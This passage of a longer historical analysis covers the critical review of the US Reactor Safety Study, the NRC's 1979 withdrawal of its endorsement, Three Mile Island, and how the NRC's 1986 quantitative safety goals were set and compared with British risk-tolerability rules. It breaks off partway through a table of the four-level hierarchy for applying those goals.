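The draft and final reports drew responses from the Environmental Protection Agency, the American Physical Society, the nuclear industry and many others. The Union of Concerned Scientists assembled 13 people to write a 200-page critique, *The Risks of Nuclear Power Reactors* (1977), which disputed the government's use of the study as proof that reactors were safe. Udall had also written to the NRC about the study, especially its executive summary. In July 1977 the NRC appointed seven outside experts to review the study under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They included past critics and defenders of the study, and people who had taken no part in the argument. Their report, *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues, 1978), examined the main criticisms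 and the study team's replies.

The curve for air crashes was based largely on recorded crashes, while the reactor curve was entirely calculated. Several reviewers of the draft had asked the team to mark where each curve stopped describing actual events and became an extrapolation, but according to Lewis and colleagues, the team did not. They added that each hazard in the charts had its own pattern of risks and benefits, so nuclear power's low position could not show whether it was worth its risks.

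The AEC's regulatory staff had accepted the comparison in 1974. Muntzing, the agency's director of regulation, wrote to Rasmussen in *Review of the Reactor Safety Study (WASH-1400)* that the risk was "smaller than most other risks to which we are exposed". There is a reasonable case for this view, but it applies only to the deaths that the charts counted and requires some limit on how wrong the estimate could be. If reactors were estimated to be 10,000 times less likely than other activities to cause fatal accidents, the estimate could be 100 times too low and they would still compare well.

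The charts left out deaths from cancer in the decades after an accident, even though the largest accident the team considered would kill more than ten times as many people through cancer as in the first year. Reviewers had repeatedly asked the team to relabel "fatalities" in the summary as "early fatalities". The team did not respond, which Lewis and colleagues called an "egregious" case of ignoring a valid comment. The NRC's press release mentioned delayed illness only to say that after a one-in-a-million accident most of it would be hard to detect among normal cases. Even a large number of extra cancers can be hard to detect if they are spread through a large enough population.

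The estimate of cancer deaths was also disputed. The team had assumed that a dose of radiation adds a fixed number of cancers, whatever a person's existing risk. The alternative assumption was that radiation multiplies the existing risk, which rises with age. This would multiply the estimate by about 1.5 if the effect lasted 30 years and by about 4 if it lasted for life. The team had also assumed that radiation received slowly causes fewer cancers, in some cases only a fifth as many. Most radiation biologists agreed that there should be some reduction but disagreed about its size. Lewis's group concluded that an upper limit of about five times the team's values, and certainly no more than ten times, would cover most expert disagreement.

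The number of early deaths depended on medical care. The team assumed that hospitals across the country would give careful supportive treatment to people exposed to high doses, so that half of those receiving 510 rads would survive. With minimal treatment, the dose that half would survive would fall to 340 rads, and about three times as many people would die. The review group thought the team's assumption was likely to hold, but noted that nobody had demonstrated such a medical response or even planned it well.

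The group did not think the team had hidden the cancers. The full report was the first to calculate delayed cancers, genetic damage and land contamination systematically, and the group counted this among the study's achievements. The problem was that most members of the public and policymakers who read any of the study read only the summary.

The angriest technical argument was over how the team estimated the rate of common-cause failures, in which several parts fail together for a shared reason. To estimate the chance that three neighbouring control rods in a boiling water reactor would all fail to insert, the team took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale between a probability for independent failures and one for linked failures. It had done the same for earthquakes.

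The probability of one rod failing was about 10⁻⁴. For the lower bound on the probability of all three failing, the team assumed that the failures were independent, which gives 10⁻¹². For the upper bound, it assumed that when one rod failed, there was a 1% chance that all would, which gives 10⁻⁶. The team used the geometric mean of the two bounds, 10⁻⁹, as its estimate. Lewis and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary average would be close to 10⁻⁶, hundreds of times higher. They saw no reason to think that either bound was realistic or that the truth lay midway between them on a logarithmic scale, and wrote that the arbitrariness of the procedure "boggles the mind".

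The error had a much smaller effect on the estimate for the whole shutdown system. In 659 reactor-years of experience, NRC staff had found one case of a scram system that would not have worked, at a US-designed reactor in Germany. If monthly tests would catch such a fault after two weeks on average, the chance of a scram failing when needed is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, four to five times the study's estimate. One case is not enough to estimate the rate precisely, but it suggests that the study's estimate was much closer than GE's one in 400 trillion.

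The study team replied more broadly that it had considered shared causes throughout the analysis, and that a shared cause could melt the core only through a sequence in one of the event trees. The review group agreed about the event trees but noted that the team had kept only the sequences that looked reasonably likely under normal analysis. A fire or earthquake could make a discarded sequence much more likely. The group recommended concentrating on the events that cause shared failures, such as fires, floods and human error, because engineers could list most of them and build defences against each.

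No analyst can list every possible accident, but Lewis and colleagues thought this objection was superficial on its own. They asked whether the study had missed any accidents that would at least double the total risk. In the three years since publication, nobody had shown that it had. Some of the reviewers therefore expected any missing accidents to raise the risk by a small factor at most, while others had "a nagging uncertainty" that something would turn up. Frank von Hippel, a physicist at Princeton, doubted that anyone could apply the method to such a complex system well enough to be confident that the chance of a core melt was far below the limit set by experience.

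The 1975 fire at Browns Ferry was the most awkward case for the study, which had not identified fire as an important cause of accidents. The study team responded with a calculation that gave the fire a one in 300 chance of melting the core. Part of that calculation concerned four valves that failed after five and a half hours because they had used up their shared supply of compressed air. The team treated the time of failure as random and calculated a 63% chance that the valves would have failed sooner. Lewis's group compared this to watching a car travel 250 miles on a tank of petrol and concluding that it had a 15% chance of travelling 500 miles on the next.

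The group declined to replace the figure of one in 300 with one of its own. It also took the fire as a reason to think the study's risk estimates were too high, because workers had saved the reactor by improvising and the study generally gave operators little credit for doing so.

The NRC said in a 1975 press release that the study team had received more than 1,800 pages of comments and carefully considered them all. Some of the team's replies did not hold up. To defend its fault trees, the team had published a chart showing 50 predicted failure rates within a factor of four of the observed rates. Lewis and colleagues found that the successful predictions were for simple devices, such as meters and switches, whose failure rate depends on a single part. The chart was therefore much weaker evidence for the analysis of large safety systems than it had appeared.

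The team's reply to critics who worried about contaminated groundwater was also inconsistent with its own figures. The team said that even in a fairly small river, carrying 13,000 cubic feet of water per second (about 32 billion litres a day), radioactive strontium would stay well below the legal limit. But the study's release rate of more than 100 curies a day would put about three billionths of a curie in each litre, ten times the limit then in force.

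The review group thought the team was only partly to blame. Most of the people competent to check the work had jobs in the nuclear industry, and many comments from outsiders were about whether nuclear power was a good idea. The report was nearly a foot thick and had no index, and readers found it very hard to follow a calculation from one appendix to another. One company told the group that most of the 45 deficiencies it had found in the draft were still in the final version. The group thought that parts of the NRC's staff had developed a "siege mentality" and would have done better to abandon the control-rod calculation much earlier.

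### Too high or too low

Lewis and colleagues delivered their report in September 1978. They called the study a conscientious and honest effort and its combination of event trees and fault trees "sound". They wanted the NRC to use the method more widely, wherever it had enough data or enough expertise to make credible judgements. They accepted expert opinion as a source of probabilities, provided that analysts labelled it clearly and stated its limits.

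They objected mainly to the precision of the results. The team had given its final probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way, and the group was certain that this was too narrow but could not say by how much. Data were scarce, and the team had not carried every uncertainty through to the final results. It had also applied its results for two reactors to 98 others without allowing for most of the differences between them. For example, the boiling water reactor it studied had an automatic pump shutdown that reduced the calculated chance of a melt after a failed scram by a factor of ten, but many other boiling water reactors lacked one.

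The group also could not tell whether the estimated chance of a core melt was too high or too low. It could be too low because the study handled shared failures poorly and left out some accidents. It could be too high because the study borrowed cautious assumptions from regulation and gave no credit for operators improvising. Some of the mistakes also raised the estimate. For example, the group called it "plain wrong" to add a tenth of each release category's probability to the neighbouring categories, as the team had done, but this increased the calculated risk.

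*Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety*, the report for the electricity industry's research institute, EPRI, agreed with Lewis's group on most technical issues, including that the study had understated its uncertainty, but disagreed about failed scrams and the direction of the error. Its analysts thought the study's results were most likely 12 times too high and, if too low, were so by a factor of less than four. Applied to the estimate for core melts, those factors would put the true frequency no higher than about one in 5,000 per reactor-year and most likely near one in 240,000. Defenders of the risk comparisons needed such a limit. But it came from an institute funded by electricity companies and a firm that had worked on the study, and it assumed that analysts could bound errors that the Lewis group had been unable to measure.

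### What the Commission withdrew

The NRC's staff at first proposed a mild response. At the meeting in December 1978, Commissioner John Ahearne pointed out that the staff's draft statement criticised the agency's past remarks about the executive summary but not the summary itself. A staff member answered that the study group had written the summary, not the AEC or the NRC. Ahearne asked whether he was sure that none of its authors had worked for either agency, and the staff member conceded that the group had included some people on loan.

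The commissioners also disagreed about whether they could use any of the study's numbers. In an earlier review, the American Physical Society had distrusted the absolute probabilities but found the study useful for ranking accidents against one another. Lewis had supported that view at the time but told the commissioners he was moving away from it. If the estimate for one accident could be wrong by a factor of 100, he did not see how anyone could rank that accident against another. Yet in its written report, his group praised the study for identifying which types of accident mattered most, which requires ranking them.

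According to the NRC transcript, the chairman, Joseph Hendrie, preferred the group's written findings to Lewis's personal opinion. Hendrie gave the example of an engineer who compares two arrangements of valves using the same data and method. An error in the valve failure rate would affect both results, so much of it would cancel out in the comparison. This argument works well for similar designs but less well for comparing a pipe break with an earthquake, because those two estimates come from different data and can be wrong in different directions.

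The Commission's policy statement of 18 January 1979 was stricter than the staff's draft. The commissioners withdrew "any explicit or implicit past endorsement of the Executive Summary" and agreed that the peer review had been inadequate. They accepted that nobody should use the study's absolute risk values uncritically in regulation or public policy. They also said the Commission "does not regard as reliable" the study's numerical estimate of the overall risk of a reactor accident. They promised to correct earlier letters and statements where necessary.

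The regulator did not withdraw the whole study. Its statement let staff use individual parts where the data and methods were good enough, and supported "the extended use of probabilistic risk assessment in regulatory decisionmaking". An attached memorandum set out what staff could and could not do.

| Use of the study | Instruction to staff |
| --- | --- |
| Comparing reactors with other hazards | Only with the wide uncertainty shown, and a warning about estimates far below what experience can confirm |
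| Ranking accidents or comparing designs | Allowed, if staff took account of the review group's criticisms and the cases were similar enough |
| Estimating the absolute failure probability of a safety system | Only with adequate data, and with either a measured uncertainty or a cautious analysis |
| Making a regulatory decision | The study's probabilities could not be the principal basis |
| Licensing a particular site | Not on the basis of the study's model of deaths and injuries until staff had refined and tested it |

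Under the memorandum, staff also had to send the review group's report and the new statement to everyone known to have received the study, and attach both documents to any further copies they distributed. They had until 30 June to write detailed procedures for risk assessment, and they had to check how far past licensing decisions had relied on the study.

Both sides overstated what had happened. On The MacNeil/Lehrer Report five days later, Taylor said that the NRC had not withdrawn its endorsement and would use the study's techniques more effectively. Kendall then said that the NRC had repudiated the study's central findings and demolished the industry's claim that reactors were proven safe. The NRC no longer stood by the study's overall risk figure but still supported its method. Lewis told viewers that reactors were not necessarily less safe than people had thought, but that "we're not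 as clear" about their safety.

Kendall wanted a review of every operating reactor and thought some should shut down. He argued that the uncertainty was now large enough that reactors might be unsafe, although nobody could prove it and it might not be true. Lewis did not think the group's report justified such a review. Neither could support his position by comparing the risk with an official limit, because the NRC still had none.

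### Three Mile Island

The withdrawal discouraged the NRC's risk analysts. Murley, who had moved to the new agency, recalled that it "had a chilling effect on the staff", according to the NRC history. On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the statement, an accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania destroyed a reactor.

The accident began with a loss of feedwater, a type of transient. A relief valve then opened and failed to close, so cooling water escaped as it would through a small broken pipe. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and much of the core melted. Rasmussen's team had identified small losses of coolant, transients and human error as major contributors to meltdown risk. The team had not studied this plant, whose reactor came from a different manufacturer than Surry's, so the accident supported its general ranking of risks rather than a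 specific prediction.

Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had warned the NRC about this ranking. They wrote that the study's findings on transients, small leaks and human error were "not adequately reflected" in the priorities of the agency's research and regulatory groups. They also warned that operators might make an accident much better or much worse in ways analysts would struggle to predict. Workers at Three Mile Island made the damage worse, although those at Browns Ferry had saved their reactor.

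Three Mile Island is weaker evidence about the study's numbers. When Lewis's group reported, the largest US commercial reactors had run for about 300 reactor-years. If the study's figure of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years was right, the chance of a melt in that time was about 1.5%. The chance was about 6% if that figure was four times too low, and about 0.13% if it was 12 times too high, as EPRI's analysts thought most likely. The accident counts against the analysts' view, but one event cannot establish a rate, and the study's figure covered only complete melts, which this was not. The containment held and nobody died of radiation soon afterwards, as the study's team had expected for most meltdowns, but a single case cannot confirm the team's estimates for the rare disasters that would kill many people.

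Official inquiries into the accident called for more use of risk assessment, and the NRC came under growing pressure to state how much risk it would accept. By 1982 its chairman, Nunzio Palladino, was describing risk assessment as important to licensing reviews, new reactor designs and decisions about what to inspect.

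## The NRC's 1986 safety goals and how their numbers were set

On 16 May 1979, seven weeks after the accident at Three Mile Island, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC, recommended that the agency consider quantitative safety goals. According to the NRC history, the committee conceded that risk was hard to calculate and that engineers would often have to rely on judgement alone, but it thought they would judge better with a quantitative goal to compare against. When Congress asked in 1976, the committee had already suggested a limit of 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year for a serious accident, meaning one about as bad as the crash of a mid-sized jet airliner.

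The Commission asked the committee to develop the idea. Two official inquiries into the accident also told the NRC to explain what level of safety it was aiming for, and a Senate bill would have required it to report a goal to Congress by June 1981. In October 1980 the Commission approved *Plan for Developing a Safety Goal* (Sege and Malsch, 1980), a work plan written by two of its officials. The plan listed questions the agency would have to decide, including how much uncertainty was acceptable, whether cost should limit what the NRC could require, whether older plants could be less safe than new ones, and whether to protect each individual or limit the total harm. Sege and Malsch scheduled a policy paper for August 1981, but the final policy came out five years later.

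The NRC's risk analysts could not wait, because studies of individual plants were already producing estimates of core damage. They suggested an interim rule.

| Estimated chance of severe core damage per year | Suggested action |
| --- | --- |
| Above 1 in 100 | Correct in days |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | Correct in months |
| 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | Correct in years |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | Consider correction |
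| Below 1 in 100,000 | No action |

This was a complete decision rule, with a deadline for each estimate. The Reactor Safety Study's figure for a core melt, one in 20,000, would have led only to "consider correction". The analysts urged users to allow for bias in the estimate, the quality of the analysis and the scale of the possible consequences, so the rule still depended partly on judgement.

### A limit, a goal and a price

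The advisory committee sent the Commission a trial proposal on 31 October 1980. The committee separated the technical task of calculating risk from the choice of criteria, which it considered mainly social and political. It proposed limits on dangerous conditions inside the reactor, on the risk to the most exposed individuals, and on the total number of deaths. Each limit had an upper number, above which the risk was unacceptable, and a lower number that served as the goal.

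The committee derived its limits on total deaths from an estimate of deaths caused by coal power. It estimated that pollution from a coal plant kills between 10 and 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity, about what a 1,000-megawatt plant generates in 14 months at full power. The committee took the bottom of that range, 10 deaths, as its upper limit on delayed cancer deaths from nuclear power, and set the goal at fewer than two. It made the limits on early deaths five times stricter.

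The committee also gave extra weight to accidents that kill many people at once. It raised the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 deaths in a single accident counted as about 4,000. An accident with ten times as many deaths therefore had to be about 16 times rarer to be equally acceptable. Farmer's 1967 line was stricter, requiring a factor of about 32.

Plants that met these limits still had to become safer if they could do so cheaply enough. Radiation regulators call this keeping risk "as low as reasonably achievable". The committee tentatively set the spending threshold at $1 million for each delayed cancer death averted and $5 million for each early death, after the extra weighting. Suppose a new valve would prevent an accident that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening each year and would cause 1,000 early deaths. Over 30 years, the valve would avert an average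 of 0.03 deaths, or about 0.12 after weighting. The owner would have to install it if it cost less than about $600,000. Without the weighting, the threshold would be $150,000.

The committee proposed a goal of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year for a large fuel melt. It doubted that anyone could show with high confidence that the true frequency was much lower, because sabotage, earthquakes and multiple failures were so hard to analyse. It therefore added a separate limit on the chance of a large release once the fuel had melted, so that an owner could not make up for a weak containment by claiming that a melt was extremely unlikely, as reactor manufacturers had said of failed scrams.

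### What the industry proposed

The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, also wanted a limit of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year on serious core damage. It reasoned that an accident as bad as Three Mile Island should happen no more than once in several decades across the expected fleet. With 200 reactors, a limit of 10⁻⁴ would allow an average of one such accident every 50 years. The Forum proposed limiting an individual's risk of death to 10⁻⁵ a year.

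The Forum was stricter than the committee on total deaths. Its limit was 0.1 a year per 1,000 megawatts of capacity, less than a tenth of what the committee's goal for cancer deaths would have allowed. But it was less demanding about how its limits would be applied. It valued a life saved at $1 million, wanted to use cost tests only for changes to plants that already had permits, and opposed making risk assessments a licensing condition for individual plants.

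Chauncey Starr, by then at the Electric Power Research Institute, proposed an upper bound of 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year, about the risk people accept in routine living. He set the design target at roughly a hundredth of the minimal risk from natural hazards, and treated the wide gap between the two as a margin for errors in the estimates. Starr also thought that owners often had financial reasons to want more safety than the public demanded, since a meltdown can ruin a plant without hurting anyone outside it. But he recognised that owners have no such reason to want a containment building or a remote site, which protect the public rather than the investment, so he wanted the NRC to set requirements for those.

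Voin Joksimovic and L. F. O'Donnell of General Atomics, a reactor designer, drew lines on a chart of frequency against harm, as Farmer had. They offered two lines for total deaths. One allowed 100 cancer deaths from an accident with a frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. The other, meant for a policy that put more emphasis on safety, allowed 0.1. The limits differ by a factor of 1,000, and no measurement of a reactor could have shown which was right.

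### From four numbers to two

After two public workshops in 1981, the Commission published a draft policy in February 1982. It contained two goals in words and four numbers. The Commission revised the draft in 1983 for a two-year trial and issued the final policy in August 1986.

| Subject of the number | 1982 draft | 1983 trial policy | 1986 policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early deaths from accidents | 0.1% of other accident risk, within 1 mile | Same, for an average person | Same as 1983 |
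| Cancer deaths | 0.1% of other cancer risk, within 50 miles | Same | 0.1%, within 10 miles |
| Large core melt | Below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year | Same | None |
| Price of reducing risk | $1,000 per person-rem | Same, mainly for plants that missed a target | None |
| Large release | None | None | Below 1 in 1 million per reactor-year, for staff to examine |

The Commission proposed that a safety improvement was worth making if it cost less than $1,000 for each person-rem it averted. A person-rem is a unit of total radiation dose, so if 1,000 people receive one rem each, the total is 1,000 person-rem. The Atomic Industrial Forum had suggested $100 per person-rem, which it equated with $1 million per life. By the same conversion, the Commission's $1,000 equals $10 million per life.

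The price had a much smaller role in 1983 than in 1982. In the 1982 draft, the Commission wanted to use it to decide how far a plant should reduce its risk below the numerical targets. In the 1983 trial policy, the Commission said a plant that met all the targets needed no further cost-benefit analysis. It also removed the phrase "as low as reasonably achievable" from the second of its two goals.

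The trial could not show how well the goals would work in licensing, because the Commission barred staff from using them there. Instead, staff compared a few earlier regulatory decisions with those the goals would have suggested. The two generally agreed, but the result depended on how staff applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. This was a weak test because the staff applying the goals already knew what the agency had decided.

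The advisory committee objected to giving the price such prominence. In March 1986 it told the Commission of its "considerable concern" that cost-benefit analysis would become a major or even the main factor in safety decisions. The Commission left the price out of the final policy. NRC staff had also wanted to avoid stating the two health targets separately, but the committee disagreed, and the Commission kept them separate.

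The core-melt target had more support. In 1985 the committee had asked for greater attention to a mean frequency of 10⁻⁴, together with a target for containment performance. The Commission replaced the number with a promise to seek reasonable assurance that no US plant would ever have such an accident. It explained that severe core damage could undermine public confidence and make the industry's future less predictable, even apart from its effects on health. The Commission probably didn't want a number because the public would have seen in a target of one in 10,000 how many meltdowns the regulator was prepared to tolerate, and the commissioners reached agreement in late June 1986, two months after the Chernobyl explosion. The NRC later used 10⁻⁴ as a working target for core damage frequency (CDF), alongside a target for large early release frequency (LERF).

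The Commission added one number, though only as a proposal for staff to study. Under the proposal, a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in a million years of reactor operation. The advisory committee had recommended the same figure that April for a "very large" release. Neither body had yet defined how large a release had to be to count.

### Deriving the two health objectives

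The 1986 policy begins with two qualitative goals. The first is that nuclear plants should cause individuals "no significant additional risk to life and health". The second is that the risk to society should be comparable to or less than that of other viable ways of generating electricity, and should not add significantly to other risks.

The Commission tested both goals with two numbers, the quantitative health objectives (QHOs). Each limits the risk from a plant to 0.1% of a risk that Americans already face. *Comprehensive Risk Metrics for Nuclear Reactor Regulation* (White 2024), a paper for a think tank that supports advanced reactors, treats the QHOs as the foundation of the NRC's later measures of risk.

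About 106,000 people died in accidents in the United States in 1980, out of a population of about 227 million. That is 4.7 × 10⁻⁴ per person per year, which rounds to 5 × 10⁻⁴. The early-death objective is 0.1% of this:

5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.001 = 5 × 10⁻⁷ per year, or one in 2 million.

Cancer killed about 416,000 people in the same year, or 1.8 × 10⁻³ per person, which rounds to 2 × 10⁻³. The cancer objective is therefore:

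2 × 10⁻³ × 0.001 = 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or one in 500,000.

The Commission applied a percentage of its own choosing, 0.1%, to measured death rates. It chose 0.1% because people living or working near a plant would have no special cause for concern at that level. It added that a risk above 0.1% would not necessarily be significant. The QHOs therefore set a level of risk that the Commission thought was low enough, but not a level that would be too high. The advisory committee's pairs of numbers had included both levels.

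The limit is tied to existing death rates, so if cars become safer and the accidental-death rate falls, a nuclear plant has to become safer to meet the same objective, even though nothing about the plant or its neighbours' exposure has changed. Starr's critics had raised the related problem that people have not necessarily accepted the risks they already live with.

For early deaths, the Commission chose to measure the risk to people within one mile of the site boundary, because calculations showed that they would generally be in the greatest danger. If nobody lives that close, analysts must assume that someone lives one mile away, so that an owner cannot meet the objective simply because the nearest houses are far off. The objective applies to the average person in the area, so someone living downwind at the boundary can face a risk higher than 5 × 10⁻⁷ while the plant still meets the objective.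 The advisory committee had instead proposed limits for the most exposed person.

For cancer risk, the Commission reduced the radius of the averaging area from 50 miles to 10. The larger circle has 25 times the area, so averaging over it can hide a high risk close to the plant. Suppose the yearly risk of fatal cancer is 10⁻⁵ within 10 miles and 10⁻⁷ between 10 and 50 miles, and the population is evenly spread. The average risk is then about 5 × 10⁻⁷ over 50 miles, a quarter of the limit, but 10⁻⁵ over 10 miles, five times the limit. Using the smaller circle protects nearby residents better but leaves out any cancers farther away.

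Analysts compare the objectives with the mean of their estimates. The Reactor Safety Study had used the median, and the difference can be large when the range of possible values is wide. If an analyst thinks the frequency of an accident is equally likely to be 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁴, the median is 10⁻⁵ but the mean is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵. The advisory committee liked the mean because greater uncertainty usually raises it, which makes a plant less likely to pass. But the mean depends heavily on the highest values, which analysts know least about. The Commission accepted that analysts using the mean still had to describe the uncertainty, and it also wanted engineering arguments to support the calculation.

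### What the objectives leave out

The QHOs cover only deaths, not land that people have to leave, property damage or cleanup costs. In 1980, the advisory committee considered the loss of farmland or an important aquifer but proposed no limit because it could not yet justify one. The Commission adopted nothing like General Atomics' line for property damage, which was based on what insurers would cover and ran through $300 million at a frequency of 10⁻⁵ per year.

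Chernobyl was one of the worst accidents in the history of nuclear power, but it would hardly register if measured by early deaths among the plant's neighbours. Radiation killed about 30 plant workers and firefighters within a few months, but no nearby resident died of acute radiation sickness. Soviet authorities moved about 115,000 people from their homes in 1986, a harm that a count of early deaths omits. The cancer objective would capture more of the harm, but only within 10 miles.

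In the 1983 statement, the Commission also excluded the rest of the nuclear fuel cycle, such as mining and waste, because it had studied those risks separately and found them small. It excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because, it said, there was no basis for measuring those risks, though it intended to do everything necessary to keep them very low. Rasmussen's team had left sabotage out of its total for the same reason. The Commission was open about this exclusion, but it means that a plant can meet the objectives without anyone knowing its total risk, and nobody showed that the missing part was small enough to ignore.

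The objectives also do not limit the total number of deaths. At a cancer risk of 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, a plant with 10,000 people living within 10 miles would cause an average of one death every 50 years. With a million people, it would cause an average of two deaths a year and still meet the objective. In 1985 the advisory committee pointed out that the cancer objective was a limit on individual risk, because it did not depend on how many people the plant affected. Commissioner Frederick Bernthal made the same point in separate views published with the final policy, writing that an owner could put a reactor in Central Park and still meet the standard.

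The Commission stated its goal for society only in words, and the goal was loose. The advisory committee estimated that coal kills 10 to 200 people per 10 billion kilowatt-hours. If that is right and coal is the competing technology, 100 large reactors running 70% of the time could kill about 600 to 12,000 people a year and still be comparable with coal. The Commission plainly did not intend to allow this, since it also said that nuclear power should not add significantly to other risks, but it never defined "significantly" with a national number.

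Without a core-melt target, the early-death objective also constrains the reactor only indirectly. The risk to a neighbour is the frequency of a melt multiplied by the chance that a melt kills that neighbour. A plant whose core melts once in 10,000 years meets the objective if one melt in 200 would kill the average person within a mile, and a plant whose core melts once in 1,000 years meets it if one melt in 2,000 would. An owner can therefore meet the objective with a reactor that melts fairly often if the plant has a strong containment and a good evacuation plan.

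Commissioner James Asselstine wanted to close the opposite gap, in which an owner relies on preventing melts and neglects the containment. In his separate views, he supported the policy as a first step but proposed that containments should fail in fewer than one in 100 severe core damage accidents. Combined with a melt frequency of 10⁻⁴, that would have given a large-release frequency of 10⁻⁶, the figure the Commission was asking its staff to examine. Some existing plants might have struggled to meet the containment limit, since the Reactor Safety Study had predicted that the containment at Peach Bottom would rupture in most melts.

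### From one reactor to a hundred

A core-melt frequency of one in 10,000 per year applies to a single reactor, and the United States had about 100. If each reactor has the same chance p of a core melt every year, and the reactors are independent, the chance of at least one melt in 20 years is 1 − (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁰, because 100 reactors over 20 years make 2,000 reactor-years.

| Chance of a core melt per reactor-year | Average number of melts in 2,000 reactor-years | Chance of at least one |
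| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 × 10⁻⁵ (the Reactor Safety Study) | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10⁻⁴ (the 1983 target) | 0.2 | about 18% |
| 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.6 | about 45% |

A fleet that exactly met the 1983 target would have had a nearly one-in-five chance of a meltdown within 20 years. In 1986 the Commission promised that no such accident would occur. For a 95% chance of 20 years without one, the average frequency would have to be about 2.6 × 10⁻⁵, or a quarter of the target.

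After Chernobyl, the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Complacency on Nuclear Safety* cited the 45% figure, taken from safety analyses of several US plants. POGO's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who* (1999), a watchdog group's report, quotes an NRC commissioner who wrote in 1985 that the Commission itself estimated "about a 50-50 chance" of another severe accident within 20 years. That corresponds to about 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year. Under the risk analysts' interim rule of 1980, the operator of a plant with that estimate would have had to correct the problem within years.

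Asselstine told a House subcommittee in May 1986 that, at the existing level of safety, the country could expect a core meltdown within 20 years, and that the release might be as large as Chernobyl's. The calculated 45% chance of a meltdown mostly supports his first claim. "Expect" is a little strong for odds slightly below even, but few people would call such a risk remote. The size of the release depends on the containment, so it can't be estimated from the core-melt frequency alone.

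In reply to a letter sent to Palladino in August 1985, the NRC pointed out that even a single early death was less likely than a core melt. That is true, and it is why a plant can miss a core-melt target but meet the QHOs. It does not address the concerns of someone worried about losing a home or about another Three Mile Island. In reply to a later letter, from May 1990, the NRC advised "considerable caution" in relying on averages of its 1985 estimates. That caution is justified if the estimates come from a few plants, since Lewis's review group had criticised the Reactor Safety Study for applying the results of two reactors to 98 others. But the same weakness would affect any claim that the fleet's average was comfortably low.

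No US reactor core melted in the 20 years after 1986, but this record only slightly favours a true melt frequency of 10⁻⁴ per reactor-year over one of 3 × 10⁻⁴. The chance of no melt in those 2,000 reactor-years was 82% at the lower frequency and 55% at the higher.

Bernthal wanted the Commission to state that, across the whole country, it expected severe core damage no more than once in 100 years on average, and an accident with substantial damage outside the plant no more than once in 1,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those limits are 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year. His core-damage limit was no stricter than the target the Commission had just dropped, but people could understand it without multiplying by the number of reactors. The limit on each reactor would also have tightened as the country built more of them, whereas a fixed limit per reactor-year would allow a fleet twice as large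 to have twice as many accidents.

Bernthal and Asselstine both voted for the policy but thought the Commission had stopped too early. The Los Angeles Times article similarly criticised the Commission for rejecting changes that would have halved the risk of a severe accident at the two Indian Point reactors near New York City, and for declaring all existing plants acceptably safe. It argued that regulators should keep reducing the risk until it was "as low as reasonably achievable", the principle that the Commission had removed from its goal in 1983.

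### The British scheme

Britain made that principle central. Frank Layfield, the inspector who led a long public inquiry into a proposed reactor at Sizewell, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive, the government's safety regulator, publish guidance on what risk was tolerable. It did so in 1988, in *The Tolerability of Risk from Nuclear Power Stations*, and revised the document in 1992.

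The two British figures for a member of the public are yearly risks of death of one in 10,000 and one in a million. Above one in 10,000, a risk is unacceptable in all but exceptional circumstances. Below one in a million, the regulator will not usually ask for further reductions. Between the two, a risk is tolerable only if the operator has made it as low as reasonably practicable. The 1992 version added a stricter benchmark of one in 100,000 for new nuclear stations.

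The regulator called risks in the middle band "tolerable" rather than "acceptable" because it thought people put up with them only in return for a benefit, and only while confident that someone is controlling them and reducing them where possible. The duty to reduce them comes from British workplace law. In a 1949 case about a miner killed by a fall of rock, the Court of Appeal held that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. A measure that costs somewhat more than its benefit may therefore still be compulsory, though it would not have been required under the NRC's $1,000 rule.

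If a plant exposed its neighbours to a yearly risk of death of 5 × 10⁻⁵, British regulators would not automatically close it, but its operator would have to justify leaving out any affordable improvement. They would normally leave alone a plant with a risk of 5 × 10⁻⁷. In the United States, the first plant would miss the QHOs by a wide margin and the second would probably meet them, but the policy does not say what should happen in either case. The comparison is rough because the British figures combine causes of death that the QHOs separate.

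The British scheme is close in structure to what the NRC's advisory committee proposed in 1980, with an upper limit, a lower goal and a duty to keep improving safety where the cost was reasonable. The Commission kept only something like the lower goal. The British scheme still relies on estimates, and an operator whose risk estimate is ten times too low can place a plant in the wrong band. The duty to reduce risk gives some protection against this error, since it requires sensible improvements even at a plant that appears to be well below the limit.

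Limits on individual risk in both Britain and the United States do not account for how many people live nearby. British nuclear inspectors addressed this in 2006 with a separate target for accidents that would kill 100 or more people, whether immediately or through later cancers. The limit is one in 100,000 per year and the objective is one in 10 million. This target would be far harder to meet for a reactor in the middle of a city than for the same reactor on a remote coast. Bernthal thought the American goals failed to make that distinction.

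## How the NRC has used its goals without making them legal limits

The 1986 policy gave the NRC's staff two goals for limiting deaths near a plant but little guidance on how to apply them. An engineer deciding whether to require a better pump cannot measure how it would change a neighbour's yearly risk of death. Calculating the risk of death from a pump failure takes many steps, each of which adds uncertainty, so the staff needed targets more closely tied to the plant's equipment.

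The NRC staff sent the Commission a plan for applying its safety goals in January 1987. According to the NRC history, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards judged the plan unsuitable and in May proposed a hierarchy of four levels. Engineers could check the lower levels more easily, and a plant that met them would probably meet the higher ones too.

| Level | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | The two goals in words |
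| 2 | The two quantitative health objectives (QHOs) |
| 3 | A large release less than once in 1 million reactor-years |
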